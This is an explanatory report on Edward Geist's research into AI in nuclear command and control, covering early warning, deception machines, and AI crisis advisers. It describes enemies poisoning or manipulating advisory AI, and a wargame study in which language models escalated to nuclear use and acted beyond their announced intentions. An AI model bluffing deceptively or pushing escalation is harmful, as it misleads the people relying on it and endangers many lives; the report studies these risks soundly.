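# Edward Geist on automation in nuclear command and control and launch decisions

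## Edward Geist's work and how a nuclear launch decision is made

Edward Geist is a historian of Russia and a senior policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research institute. He writes about how artificial intelligence affects nuclear deterrence, the use of retaliatory threats to dissuade an enemy from attacking. Much of this work concerns nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. He stresses the danger that people will base decisions on information from machines, or on fears about what a rival's machines can find, more than the danger that a machine will fire weapons by itself.

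Geist said in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) that new AI capabilities might make people think they will lose if they hesitate, which could give them "itchier trigger fingers" while humans are "still quote-unquote in control". He told a radio host in KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...* (2023) that the military is "not so eager to replace human decision-makers with machines", though it is very interested in other uses of AI.

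Geist trained as a historian at the University of North Carolina, where he finished his PhD in 2013. His dissertation compared Soviet and American civil defense in the Cold War, according to *Edward Geist*, a profile from his time as a fellow at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). He returned to the subject in his book *Armageddon Insurance* (2019). His two main texts on AI and nuclear war are *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND paper written with Andrew Lohn, an engineer who works on machine learning, and *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023, paperback 2025), a book he wrote alone.

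### From sensor to launch

Launching nuclear weapons is the last step in a chain. In the United States, that chain runs through perhaps 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Hays (2026) follows the chain through an imagined Russian first strike in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

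The first step is early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign, and American practice is to seek confirmation from an independent kind of sensor, such as ground radar, so that one faulty instrument cannot raise the alarm alone. The radar network that the United States designed in the mid-1950s already used automated signal processing to filter cluttered returns, and by the 1970s American warning satellites used automated recognition to pick missile plumes out of the background. Newer AI would combine data from many more sensors, some of lower quality. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from satellites that have never passed the formal certification for nuclear use.

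Assessment happens in a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. The first weighs the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes for these steps, and a submarine-launched or regional attack only a few. Algorithms at this stage have to separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms planted by hackers. Hays points out that clearer data could give more people time to confer. It could also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for its errors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, expects this bias to be worst under the time pressure and ambiguity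 of a crisis.

Military and civilian advisers then present the president with options, either from a library of prepared plans or from plans that Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, has adapted to the crisis. A decision support system, which is software that advises people on a decision but cannot carry it out, would operate at this stage.

Only the president can order a nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) states that he may seek advice, but his advisers must then transmit and implement his decision. He proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him, and picks an option.

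In the execution stage, that choice becomes short encrypted orders, which are sent by satellite, radio and, for submerged submarines, very low frequency signals from aircraft trailing long antennas. Crews check each order against sealed codes. Two people must act together, and most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only to an authorized command. Bombers can still turn back after this point, but land-based missiles cannot. Software might help verify the orders or spot anomalies, but Hays notes that the designers of the locks meant them to slow the process, which conflicts with software tuned for speed.

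At the last steps, the American system keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the system can fire. People also decide at the earlier steps, but they use information that software has sorted for them. Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone would put American launchers or command platforms under autonomous control, and argued that AI does not need such control to have influence. In a companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) warned that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without directly controlling the weapons.

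Shanahan reached much the same view seven years later. He found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter them indirectly, through intelligence sensors, conventional weapons networks and the language models that analysts use. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. His finding about direct use may be too strong. The head of Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025, in testimony that Hays quotes, that there were opportunities to move toward adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture", with humans keeping authority over it.

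### First-strike stability and crisis stability

Whether a given piece of automation makes war more or less likely depends on how the war would start. Geist and Lohn distinguish first-strike stability from crisis stability. First-strike stability means that no state can launch a surprise attack without fear of devastating retaliation. It depends on a second-strike force, nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate, which in practice mostly means submarines and mobile missiles. Crisis stability means that a crisis, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, can be managed without escalating to nuclear use.

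A government considering a surprise attack in peacetime cannot gain from it if retaliation is certain and overwhelming, however timid the victim's leaders may be. Automatic retaliation from secure forces is therefore the best deterrent against this kind of attack, as Geist and Lohn accept.

In a crisis, both sides are moving nuclear forces to signal resolve, neither leader wants to look weak, and misread signals and accidents are more likely. Leaders need to be able to wait, and to respond to a minor incident on a small scale. Under the same arrangement, an automatic response would remove both options, and a mistake at sea or a faulty radar reading could trigger the full retaliation that planners had meant for a surprise attack. Geist and Lohn write that large automatic retaliation in these circumstances is "a recipe for disaster".

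Launch under attack means firing one's missiles while the enemy's are still in flight, and it brings the two conditions into direct conflict. (Hays calls this launch on tactical warning and uses "launch under attack" only for a launch that waits until the first detonations.) The need for assured retaliation pushes governments toward the policy because it saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. But the decision then rests on warning data and a few minutes' thought, and warning systems can fail, as the Soviet one did in the false alarm of 1983.

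Geist and Lohn use Russia as their example. Russia once expected to rely on mobile missiles, which are hard to find, and to scrap its large silo-based ones. As Russian leaders grew worried that American sensors might track the mobile launchers, they invested in a large new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and moved toward what Geist and Lohn regard as a launch-under-attack posture.

A state can fear that AI has made its mobile missile launchers vulnerable well before it has. Geist and Lohn draw on unpublished RAND modeling of how many weapons it takes to be reasonably sure of destroying one mobile launcher. Even if the attacker knows exactly where the launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in the air. With a ten-minute flight, the attacker needs three warheads of 475 kilotons or five of 100 kilotons. One or two cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough, but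 the attacker would have to bring them close in full view of an alarmed opponent. Better image recognition does not remove these limits. AI might still unsettle the balance, in their phrase, by working "just well enough to feed uncertainty", because a state that doubts its second-strike force has reason to fire early. Geist's remark about trigger fingers refers to this danger, which arises without any machine making a launch decision.

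### The 2017 workshops and their three camps

The 2018 paper combines its authors' own analysis with what they heard at three RAND workshops, which looked ahead to the year 2040.

The first workshop met in Santa Monica on May 1, 2017. Its 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, considered four imagined futures: a Russia with a large advantage in strategic weapons, a China at nuclear parity with the United States and Russia, a Pakistan that stops an Indian invasion with tactical nuclear weapons, and a collapsing North Korea that strikes its neighbors. In each, they looked for uses of AI that might tempt nuclear states.

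The second, in San Francisco on May 25, brought together 19 people. Seven placed themselves in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into subgroups. One, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In that technique, one neural network learns to make fakes by trying to fool another. The group held that most machine learning is inherently vulnerable to such deception, so states will always be able to hide their launchers.

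The third workshop met in Arlington, Virginia, on June 9. Its 15 participants included officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department, and the organizers asked them what they would do about the problems the earlier groups had raised.

Geist and Lohn grouped the opinions participants expressed in these discussions into three camps and labeled each one. They sorted people by what they expected from AI that improves a great deal but remains fallible, setting aside the extreme cases in which AI research stalls or produces superintelligence.

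*Complacents* thought the technical problems were too hard for AI to change much. They expected that sensors would never collect enough data and that decoys would keep working. They also thought that judging whether to escalate a nuclear conflict takes so many kinds of knowledge that a computer could do it better than people only if it were better at thinking in general.

*Alarmists* expected AI to upset the balance, and some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. A few had worked on earlier attempts to build such algorithms and were troubled by how poorly the programs worked and by their inability to weigh the emotional and ethical side of a decision. Alarmists also argued that an AI can do harm merely by appearing effective, because a rival will act on its fear of the system.

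*Subversionists* started from how easily an enemy can fool machine learning. A state that knows how to hide its launchers from an enemy's AI can worry less about its second-strike force, but one that thinks it can stop an enemy's AI from recognizing an incoming attack may decide that a first strike is worth trying.

This is thin evidence. At most fifty people took part, in three American cities, all invited by one institute. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, so the paper does not name them and outsiders cannot check who held which view or why. The paper does not say how many people belonged to each camp, and several of its findings are only that participants "seemed to agree" on something. Geist and Lohn suspected that Complacents were underrepresented, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. The paper's main result,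 that participants overall saw significant potential for AI to undermine nuclear stability by 2040, therefore shows what a concerned and well-informed group thought plausible and cannot support an estimate of probability.

The paper's AI examples are also dated. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was beating the world champion during the week of the second workshop, and the next milestone the paper names is the computer game StarCraft. The paper does not mention the language models that worry Shanahan. Its reasoning about stability does not depend on the AI of the time, because it rests on what leaders believe and how long they have to decide.

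### The 2023 book and later reports

Of the three camps, the Subversionists come closest to the position Geist developed on his own in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. According to Lin's (2025) review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, the book's central argument is that more sensors and faster computers will not give commanders a complete view of a war. Some of the data will be wrong, often because of enemy deception, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot show which. Each added source also makes it harder to fit everything into one consistent picture, and the need for computing power can grow faster than anyone can supply it. Geist told KBIA that nobody can "make up for knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer".

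Lin, who admires the book, qualifies the second point by noting that the mathematics proves the task intractable only in the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and approximate answers may be good enough.

Geist expects AI to favor the side that is hiding over the side that is searching. He uses the term "fog-of-war machines" for AI-aided tools that deceive an enemy's sensors and analysts. His 2018 paper with Lohn focused mainly on the fear that retaliatory forces might become easy to find. His later book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*, argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if those forces stay safe, according to its abstract.

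Two of his recent RAND reports bear on command and control. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025) proposes a framework for identifying the fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. In *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues (2025) present a prototype simulation in which programmed agents represent the decision-makers in a nuclear crisis, including their misperceptions and irrational choices. Analysts can use it in planning, well before any warning of an attack, to test their assumptions and find strategies that carry more risk of escalation than they appear to. It is not designed to predict what a particular leader would do or to identify good strategies.

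## AI in early warning of a nuclear attack

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, and within minutes it reported four more. The warnings came from Oko, a new satellite system that watched American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines, and the computer gave them its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

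Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not the five that the system had reported. He also distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radars did not confirm an attack, though they could detect missiles only after they rose over the horizon. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the software had misidentified as rocket plumes.

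Petrov assumed, without evidence from the satellite data, that the Americans would start a war with a large attack. He could have been wrong, since they could conceivably have begun with a small salvo against Soviet leaders or their communications. Engineers could have written his reasoning into the software as a rule that discounts very small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could then have exploited it by launching only five missiles at first.

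### More reliable warning and its risks

Geist and Lohn cite the 1983 malfunction to show the risk in launch under attack, which makes retaliation more certain but can start a war over a faulty warning. They argue that AI could reduce that risk by making warning systems more reliable. Software that could tell reflected sunlight from a rocket plume would have prevented the 1983 alarm. A state that trusted its warning systems could keep the option of firing early with less danger of responding to a false alarm, and Geist and Lohn expect this to make accidental escalation less likely in a crisis. Better intelligence would also make it harder to prepare an attack in secret.

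They say the wider benefits of better intelligence depend on demanding conditions. Rivals would need equal access to the technology, because the weaker side would otherwise feel exposed and grow more suspicious. Rivals would also need to have benign intentions, and officials would need good grounds for trusting the whole system, including the parts that do not use AI. The participants in the 2017 workshops agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

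Geist and Lohn also point out that an aggressor that believes it can predict escalation may take provocative steps that uncertainty would have discouraged. For instance, a government that does not know how its opponent would react to a blockade has a reason to hold back, but it loses that reason if it trusts a forecast that the opponent will give in.

A warning system can also miss a real attack. Geist and Lohn describe an attacker that thinks it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the defender's AI will classify as safe. Even if the attacker is wrong, acting on this belief can start a nuclear war, because the defender will detect the missiles and retaliate.

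People can make the same error without any AI. Geist told KBIA that a president might mistake a real attack for a false alarm and fail to retaliate until it was too late. He gave this as an example of how a state could win a nuclear war, which he thinks is possible only if its adversary lets it win. Engineers therefore cannot make a warning system safe just by having it raise fewer alarms.

### What an alarm is worth

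How seriously officers should take an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. The following example and its numbers were made up for this report and do not come from Geist, although his book includes an appendix called "A Bayesian Perspective on Camouflage, Concealment, and Deception".

A hypothetical sensor detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 each time officers consult it, ten million consultations would include about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect nearly all of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack when the alarm sounds would be roughly 1 percent.

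In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 10 before the alarm. The same alarm from the same sensor would then raise that chance to 99 percent. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 999 here.

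In peacetime, adding a second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, would help much more than cutting the first sensor's false-alarm rate to a tenth. The lower false-alarm rate would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1 percent to only about 9 percent. A second sensor would repeat only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, while both sensors would catch nearly all of the 100 real attacks, so if both gave an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 91 percent.

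That gain disappears if one cause can fool both sensors. If a deception sets them off together, the second sensor rules out none of the 10,000 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is real stays near 1 percent. Officers who believed the sensors were independent would think it was 91 percent.

The same reasoning applies when the sensor raises no alarm. If the chance of an attack during a crisis starts at 1 in 10, the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 9,000. If the enemy has learned to get half of its possible attacks past the sensor, the chance falls only to about 1 in 20.

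A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, but someone has to supply the starting odds. Geist and Lohn note that there has never been a nuclear exchange, so there are no real data to train on. Petrov's shift came at a very tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. An officer who put the odds of an American attack at 1 in 10 that night, and trusted the sensor, would have treated the alarm as almost certainly real.

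### Why a bigger computer may not help

Military leaders have long hoped that enough sensors and computers would remove such doubts. Lin, citing Geist's book, notes that the U.S. Air Force chief of staff predicted in 1996 that it would be possible in the first quarter of the twenty-first century to find and target anything moving on the surface of the earth. In the chapter "No Place to Hide?", Geist traces the same hope back to SAGE, the computerized air-defense network of the 1950s. He argues that the repeated disappointments follow from theoretical computer science, not just from immature technology.

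Part of Geist's argument concerns knowledge that nobody has. Enemy agents may plant reports of troop movements, faulty sensors may distort the data on a missile test, and meteorologists, he adds, "might be drunk or simply incompetent". Analysts therefore need a theory of which data to discount. Lin explains that more data cannot supply that theory, because the new data would be just as doubtful. If the theory is wrong, applying it makes the result worse.

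The 1983 software assumed that a bright source of heat over a missile field is a rocket. A faster computer running the same program would have reached the same wrong answer sooner. In the commentary *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal write that any method of combining sensor data depends on the assumptions built into it, and that wrong assumptions will produce wrong conclusions even for a superintelligent AI.

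Geist also argues that reasoning under uncertainty is computationally intractable, meaning that the work can grow so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer would finish in time. If a picture of the battlefield consists of 30 yes-or-no questions, it has about a billion possible combinations of answers. With 40 questions, it has about a trillion. Good algorithms avoid checking every combination in many cases, but no known algorithm does so in all cases. Geist compares the problem to a bureaucracy in which one form can require another before anyone may sign it, so an approval may take centuries however hard the clerks work.

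Intractability results of this kind usually rest on an unproved assumption. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact reasoning in Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing how uncertain facts depend on one another, is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, that P does not equal NP, was still unresolved in late November 2026. If it were false, Geist's point about intractability would lose its usual foundation, but false data would be just as much of a problem.

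Lin notes that even if the conjecture is true, it rules out a fast method only for the worst cases. Designers who rely on this would have to show that commanders will never face such a case, which they may be able to do if they know the particular problem in detail.

Lin's other suggested solution is to use approximate methods, some of which guarantee, for example, an answer within a factor of two of the best possible. That could be good enough for warning, since officers would probably treat a 1 percent and a 2 percent chance of attack alike. Such guarantees hold only if the designers' simplifying assumptions are correct.

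Other writers disagree about how relevant complexity theory is to AI. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, dismisses it as a practical guide, arguing that its results mainly describe fully general, deterministic solutions as problems grow without limit. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) grants that most of the results concern the worst case and that AI often gets around them with rules of thumb. But it argues that these rules have limits too, and that there are classes of problems that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve approximately.

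Both of Lin's workarounds are less reliable against an enemy. An attacker will look for a sensor's weak points, so cases that are rare in ordinary use may be common in war. Geist and Blumenthal also note that approximation methods sometimes give wrong answers, which an enemy could learn to provoke.

Computational intractability is a minor obstacle to detecting a long-range missile launch. The missile burns very hot for several minutes, and computers of the 1970s could already pick its plume out of the background. Intractability is a more serious obstacle for software that combines thousands of weak clues to judge whether an enemy is preparing to attack, and the quality of those clues is also doubtful.

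### Fog-of-war machines

Geist and Blumenthal introduced the term "fog of war machines" in 2019 for "automated deception planners designed to exacerbate knowledge quality problems". Geist's book has a chapter on them, "Fog-of-War Machines", after one called "Recipe for a WOPR". WOPR is the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames* that fills American warning screens with phantom Soviet missiles.

A state building a machine to deceive its enemy would start from data on its own forces, which it knows far better than the enemy does. It could then train a generative adversarial network to produce sensor signatures that look like those of real military targets. It could also try to confuse the enemy. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated image that looks like a furnished room at first glance but contains no object that a person or a program can identify. They suggest that a military could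 create the same effect on the ground with decoys, fake radio traffic and carefully arranged real equipment.

Software for spotting fakes would probably help little, in their view, because it has to learn from genuine examples. A state can mix fakes into its everyday signals so that the enemy never collects a sample without them.

In her 2025 review of Geist in *Insight Turkey*, Çise Karadeniz lists other components, including fake signals intelligence and physical objects designed to mislead an AI classifier. She also describes what Geist calls engineered multistability, in which a state deliberately creates situations that fit several interpretations, none of which the enemy can quickly confirm or rule out.

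Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents Edward Geist as a cautious voice who thinks deception may allow nuclear deterrence to hold, because an attacker could not be sure of finding the retaliatory forces it was targeting. In early warning, however, the defender is the one searching, and the tools that hide a missile launcher from an enemy could also hide preparations for an attack. Officers with a few minutes to decide are badly placed to judge evidence that was designed to be ambiguous.

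Geist and Blumenthal expected the result to be "a more jittery world". States that know they cannot see what an enemy is hiding will feel insecure and keep their forces on alert for longer, which is tiring and expensive. Efforts to build trust would also suffer, since each side could suspect that what the other showed it was fake.

Their evidence comes mostly from computer-generated images, and fooling an infrared satellite and a radar at once is a different task. They also quote the strategist Paul Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove a deception will work. Nevertheless, in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette, Geist and five other RAND researchers urged the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception.

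### Could an outsider fake an attack?

In the interview that KBIA carried in December 2023, Scott Simon of NPR asked Geist about a skilled group in another country convincing the United States and Russia that each is attacking the other. Geist replied that this "remains pretty difficult", at least for now, partly because of how governments try to confirm that an attack is under way.

The United States checks one kind of sensor against another, so someone forging signs of an attack would have to plant a false heat signature in the satellite data and then, minutes later, radar tracks that matched it in position and speed. The second sensor provides this protection only as long as the two sources stay independent.

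AI could make satellite and radar warnings less independent of each other. If a single model combines the two sets of data, one error or intrusion can corrupt both, and officers may see one high-confidence result instead of comparing two. Because officers tend to accept a machine's output, they would be less likely to catch the error.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a related concern, which specialists raised at a roundtable of more than 60 people in Washington in February 2026. They noted that AI is already part of some nuclear command and control systems, and thought that using it to combine data from early-warning sites might increase the risk of accidental error. They also saw possible benefits, such as better processing of intelligence. These are expert opinions, not measurements of a working system. The Federation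 recommends testing nuclear-related AI for false alarms, enemy manipulation and loss of accuracy over time, and testing the people and the software together.

One panelist argued that delay can prevent escalation because it gives diplomats time to talk. Faster warning helps if leaders use the extra minutes to check the alarm rather than to fire sooner. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states with more confidence in their second-strike forces appear less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation, though he stresses that it is early to judge. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real.

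## AI advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis

Even when a leader has time to wait, a decision support system could strongly influence what they decide. Geist and Lohn used AI advice and the tracking of mobile missile launchers as the two main examples in their 2018 paper. They feared that leaders would come to trust an advisory system before it deserved their trust.

### The trusted adviser

Geist and Lohn acknowledged that the game of Go is far simpler than nuclear war, because the players take turns and the rules define every move. But they thought that by 2040 an AI system might well outplay people in parts of a military wargame, an exercise in which players make the decisions of commanders or governments in an imagined conflict. They argued that commanders who saw this would probably rate the system's suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers.

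People already let software choose their driving routes, arrange their meetings and answer simple emails. Geist and Lohn worried that these successes would strengthen officials' trust in AI advice on nuclear war, even though nuclear war has little in common with routine tasks. They expected officials to gradually give AI more weight in decisions about going to war, escalating and even launching nuclear weapons.

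An AI program's skill at games is weak evidence that it would show good judgment in a crisis. Programs have improved quickly at games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, and in 2022 a program from Meta played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, at a human level. But a game has a score, and a program can learn whatever raises it. A president may want to avoid war, protect an ally and keep the respect of rivals all at once, and nobody has written down how much of one goal to give up for another.

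Some workshop participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Geist and Lohn noticed that the split seemed to follow age, and suggested that the people in charge by 2040 would be more willing to give up some control. They called the age pattern anecdotal and gave no ages or numbers.

Shanahan expects AI advice to reach leaders indirectly as well, through the language models that analysts use. Each effect may be small, but he warns that failures can compound.

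### Why the advice could be wrong

Since there has never been a nuclear exchange, engineers would have to train an adviser on simulations, wargames and exercises, which reflect their designers' ideas of how a nuclear crisis would go. If the adviser is a language model, the history in its training data also influences its advice. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe Napoleonic wargames in which AI players running France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They take this as a sign that the models were partly reciting history. An adviser with the same tendency might treat a new crisis as a repeat of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

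The lack of real cases also makes the advice hard to check. An adviser that gives bad advice in one crisis out of four would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting through ten crises without a mistake, and one that fails in one crisis out of twenty would have about a 60 percent chance. Ten successes in a row would be weak evidence that the adviser is good enough, and the world has had few crises as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. Engineers can run thousands of simulated crises, but these measure only how well the adviser does in the simulation.

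Nuclear advice also differs from navigation or scheduling because somebody wants it to fail. Geist and Lohn describe three ways an enemy could interfere.

Hackers could change the data going into the system or the advice coming out. They could alter the advice on its way to the leader's screen without tampering with the system itself.

An enemy could also tamper with the training data. An insider might replace some of it, or the enemy might plant false examples in public sources. The enemy could even do this without touching a computer, by behaving misleadingly for years so that the system learns a false precedent. For example, the enemy might hold large missile exercises every spring until the system treats them as harmless.

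States can influence training data even without targeting a particular system. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* in which Hannah Waight and colleagues found that language models give more regime-friendly answers when prompted in the language of a country that tightly controls its press. The researchers did not test strategic advice.

Finally, an enemy could manipulate the inputs to a finished system. Researchers have changed images too slightly for people to notice and still made software assign them to whatever category the researchers chose. In a crisis, an enemy might do the equivalent by moving forces in a certain pattern or issuing statements in a certain order. Geist and Lohn thought this might be harder than fooling an image classifier, because the enemy may not know all the information the system uses. But the method does not require access to the system, so good computer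 security would not rule it out.

Testers can look for these weaknesses by playing the enemy. To be fully effective, they would have to think of every attack a real enemy might invent, which Geist and Lohn call an "impossibly tall" order. They add that every military system faces the same problem.

### Automation bias

Poor advice does less damage if the people receiving it look for mistakes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that their willingness to look changes as a technology matures. Automation bias is most dangerous early on, in what he calls "hype periods", because people see the technology as a cure-all and think it works better than it does. The harm is trivial if a calculator splits a restaurant bill wrongly, but it could be enormous if an algorithm misidentifies a missile launch.

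Later, the system can instead improve faster than its reputation, creating a "trust gap" in which people reject advice they should take. Horowitz's goal is calibration, meaning that people trust a system as much as its performance warrants.

His account helps explain why the workshop participants thought a new capability would be riskiest when it first appears. They expected the risk to fall as the technology improved and people learned its limits, and Geist and Lohn added that this is more likely if the capability arrives in peacetime. But a crisis adviser could remain in this early period for a long time. Its users would often practice with it in exercises but almost never use it in a real crisis, so they would have few chances to discover that they trusted it too much or too little.

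In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to AI advice. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice that they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser's competence was described also affected the results.

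The participants were members of the public doing a short task with nothing at stake, so the numbers may not apply to trained officers. But the pattern fits Geist and Lohn's concern about trust carried over from routine tasks. A leader who uses AI every day without knowing how it fails could resemble the participants who trusted it most.

### What a good adviser could offer

Human advisers have many of the same weaknesses as an AI adviser. Geist and Lohn point out that these advisers have never seen a nuclear exchange either, and they too learn from history and exercises. Enemies can also deceive them. An AI adviser should therefore be compared with the tired, frightened people who would otherwise advise the president. Geist and Lohn expected AI eventually to make fewer errors than people at some of these tasks, and thought it would then make nuclear war less likely.

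Geist and Lohn also raised a "highly optimistic possibility", which they named radical transparency, in which a state shares its advisory algorithm with its adversary. The adversary could enter a planned action, such as a blockade, and would know not to try it if the algorithm recommended escalation. They thought that distributing a robust algorithm widely might make miscalculation "nearly impossible".

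Geist and Lohn recognized that an adversary who knows exactly where the threshold lies can do anything that falls just short of it, and can study the algorithm for ways to fool it. They answered that designers should assume an enemy will obtain the algorithm anyway and should make it secure under that assumption, a rule they took from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs.

The comparison with cryptography is only partly apt. A cipher can remain secure after the enemy learns its design because its users still have a secret key, but an advisory algorithm has no obvious equivalent of that key. An enemy with a copy of the algorithm could try millions of inputs in private until it found one that produced the advice it wanted.

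Sharing the algorithm would also show the adversary only the advice, which the president could reject. The adversary would not know what secret intelligence the real system was using. With a language model, the adversary would need the exact instructions too, since small changes in wording can alter the answer. Radical transparency might still correct some gross misunderstandings, such as a belief that the other side would ignore an attack on an ally.

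### Machines and coercive bargaining

An AI adviser could be accurate, secure and well understood and still recommend dangerous threats. In his KBIA interview, Geist said he worried less about machines surpassing human intelligence than about their being "equipped to be more ruthless".

Geist based his argument on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers in the 1960s. Schelling argued that the more rational side does not always win. In Geist's example, a negotiator threatens something terrible, then takes out his hearing aid and throws it away while his opponent watches. The negotiator can no longer hear an argument or a counteroffer, so his opponent has to give in or risk the threatened outcome.

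Suppose, for example, that a state gains 1 point if it presses its claim and its rival backs down, but loses 100 points if the rival retaliates. Pressing the claim is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. If everyone knows that the rival is too sensible to retaliate, the chance is zero and the state should press on. The rival can protect itself by appearing just unreasonable enough to raise the chance above 1 percent.

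The method works only if the other side can yield. If both negotiators throw away their hearing aids, neither can hear the other offer a way out. Two governments that follow advice to stand firm could end up in the same position, even if each adviser was right that firmness usually works.

When his interviewer suggested that machines would be ruthless because they lack morality, Geist replied that people "all too often lack moral scruples" too. He worried instead that machines might be better than people at this kind of bargaining, a possibility he raised as a question.

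### The King's College simulations

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, offers some evidence on that question. Payne had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

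In each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at cities, occurred in 76 percent. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes tended not to deter opponents, who de-escalated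 after only a quarter of them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

*The wins leave out games that a model played against itself. The last column includes them.*

Claude's bargaining resembled what Geist feared. When the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, which built trust. At the middle levels of escalation, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. Gemini relied more on seeming unpredictable, a tactic closer to Schelling's hearing aid, and lost 8 of its 12 games against other models. Some of this style came from the instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and full of bravado. Gemini repeated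 that description when explaining its choices.

GPT-5.2's results matter most for testing an AI adviser. The model was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one against another model, but when there was a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. Testers who had seen only the games without deadlines could have concluded that the model was safe, although a real launch decision may allow only minutes. Payne cautions that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the accompanying stories, including one in which the side that hesitated would face annihilation.

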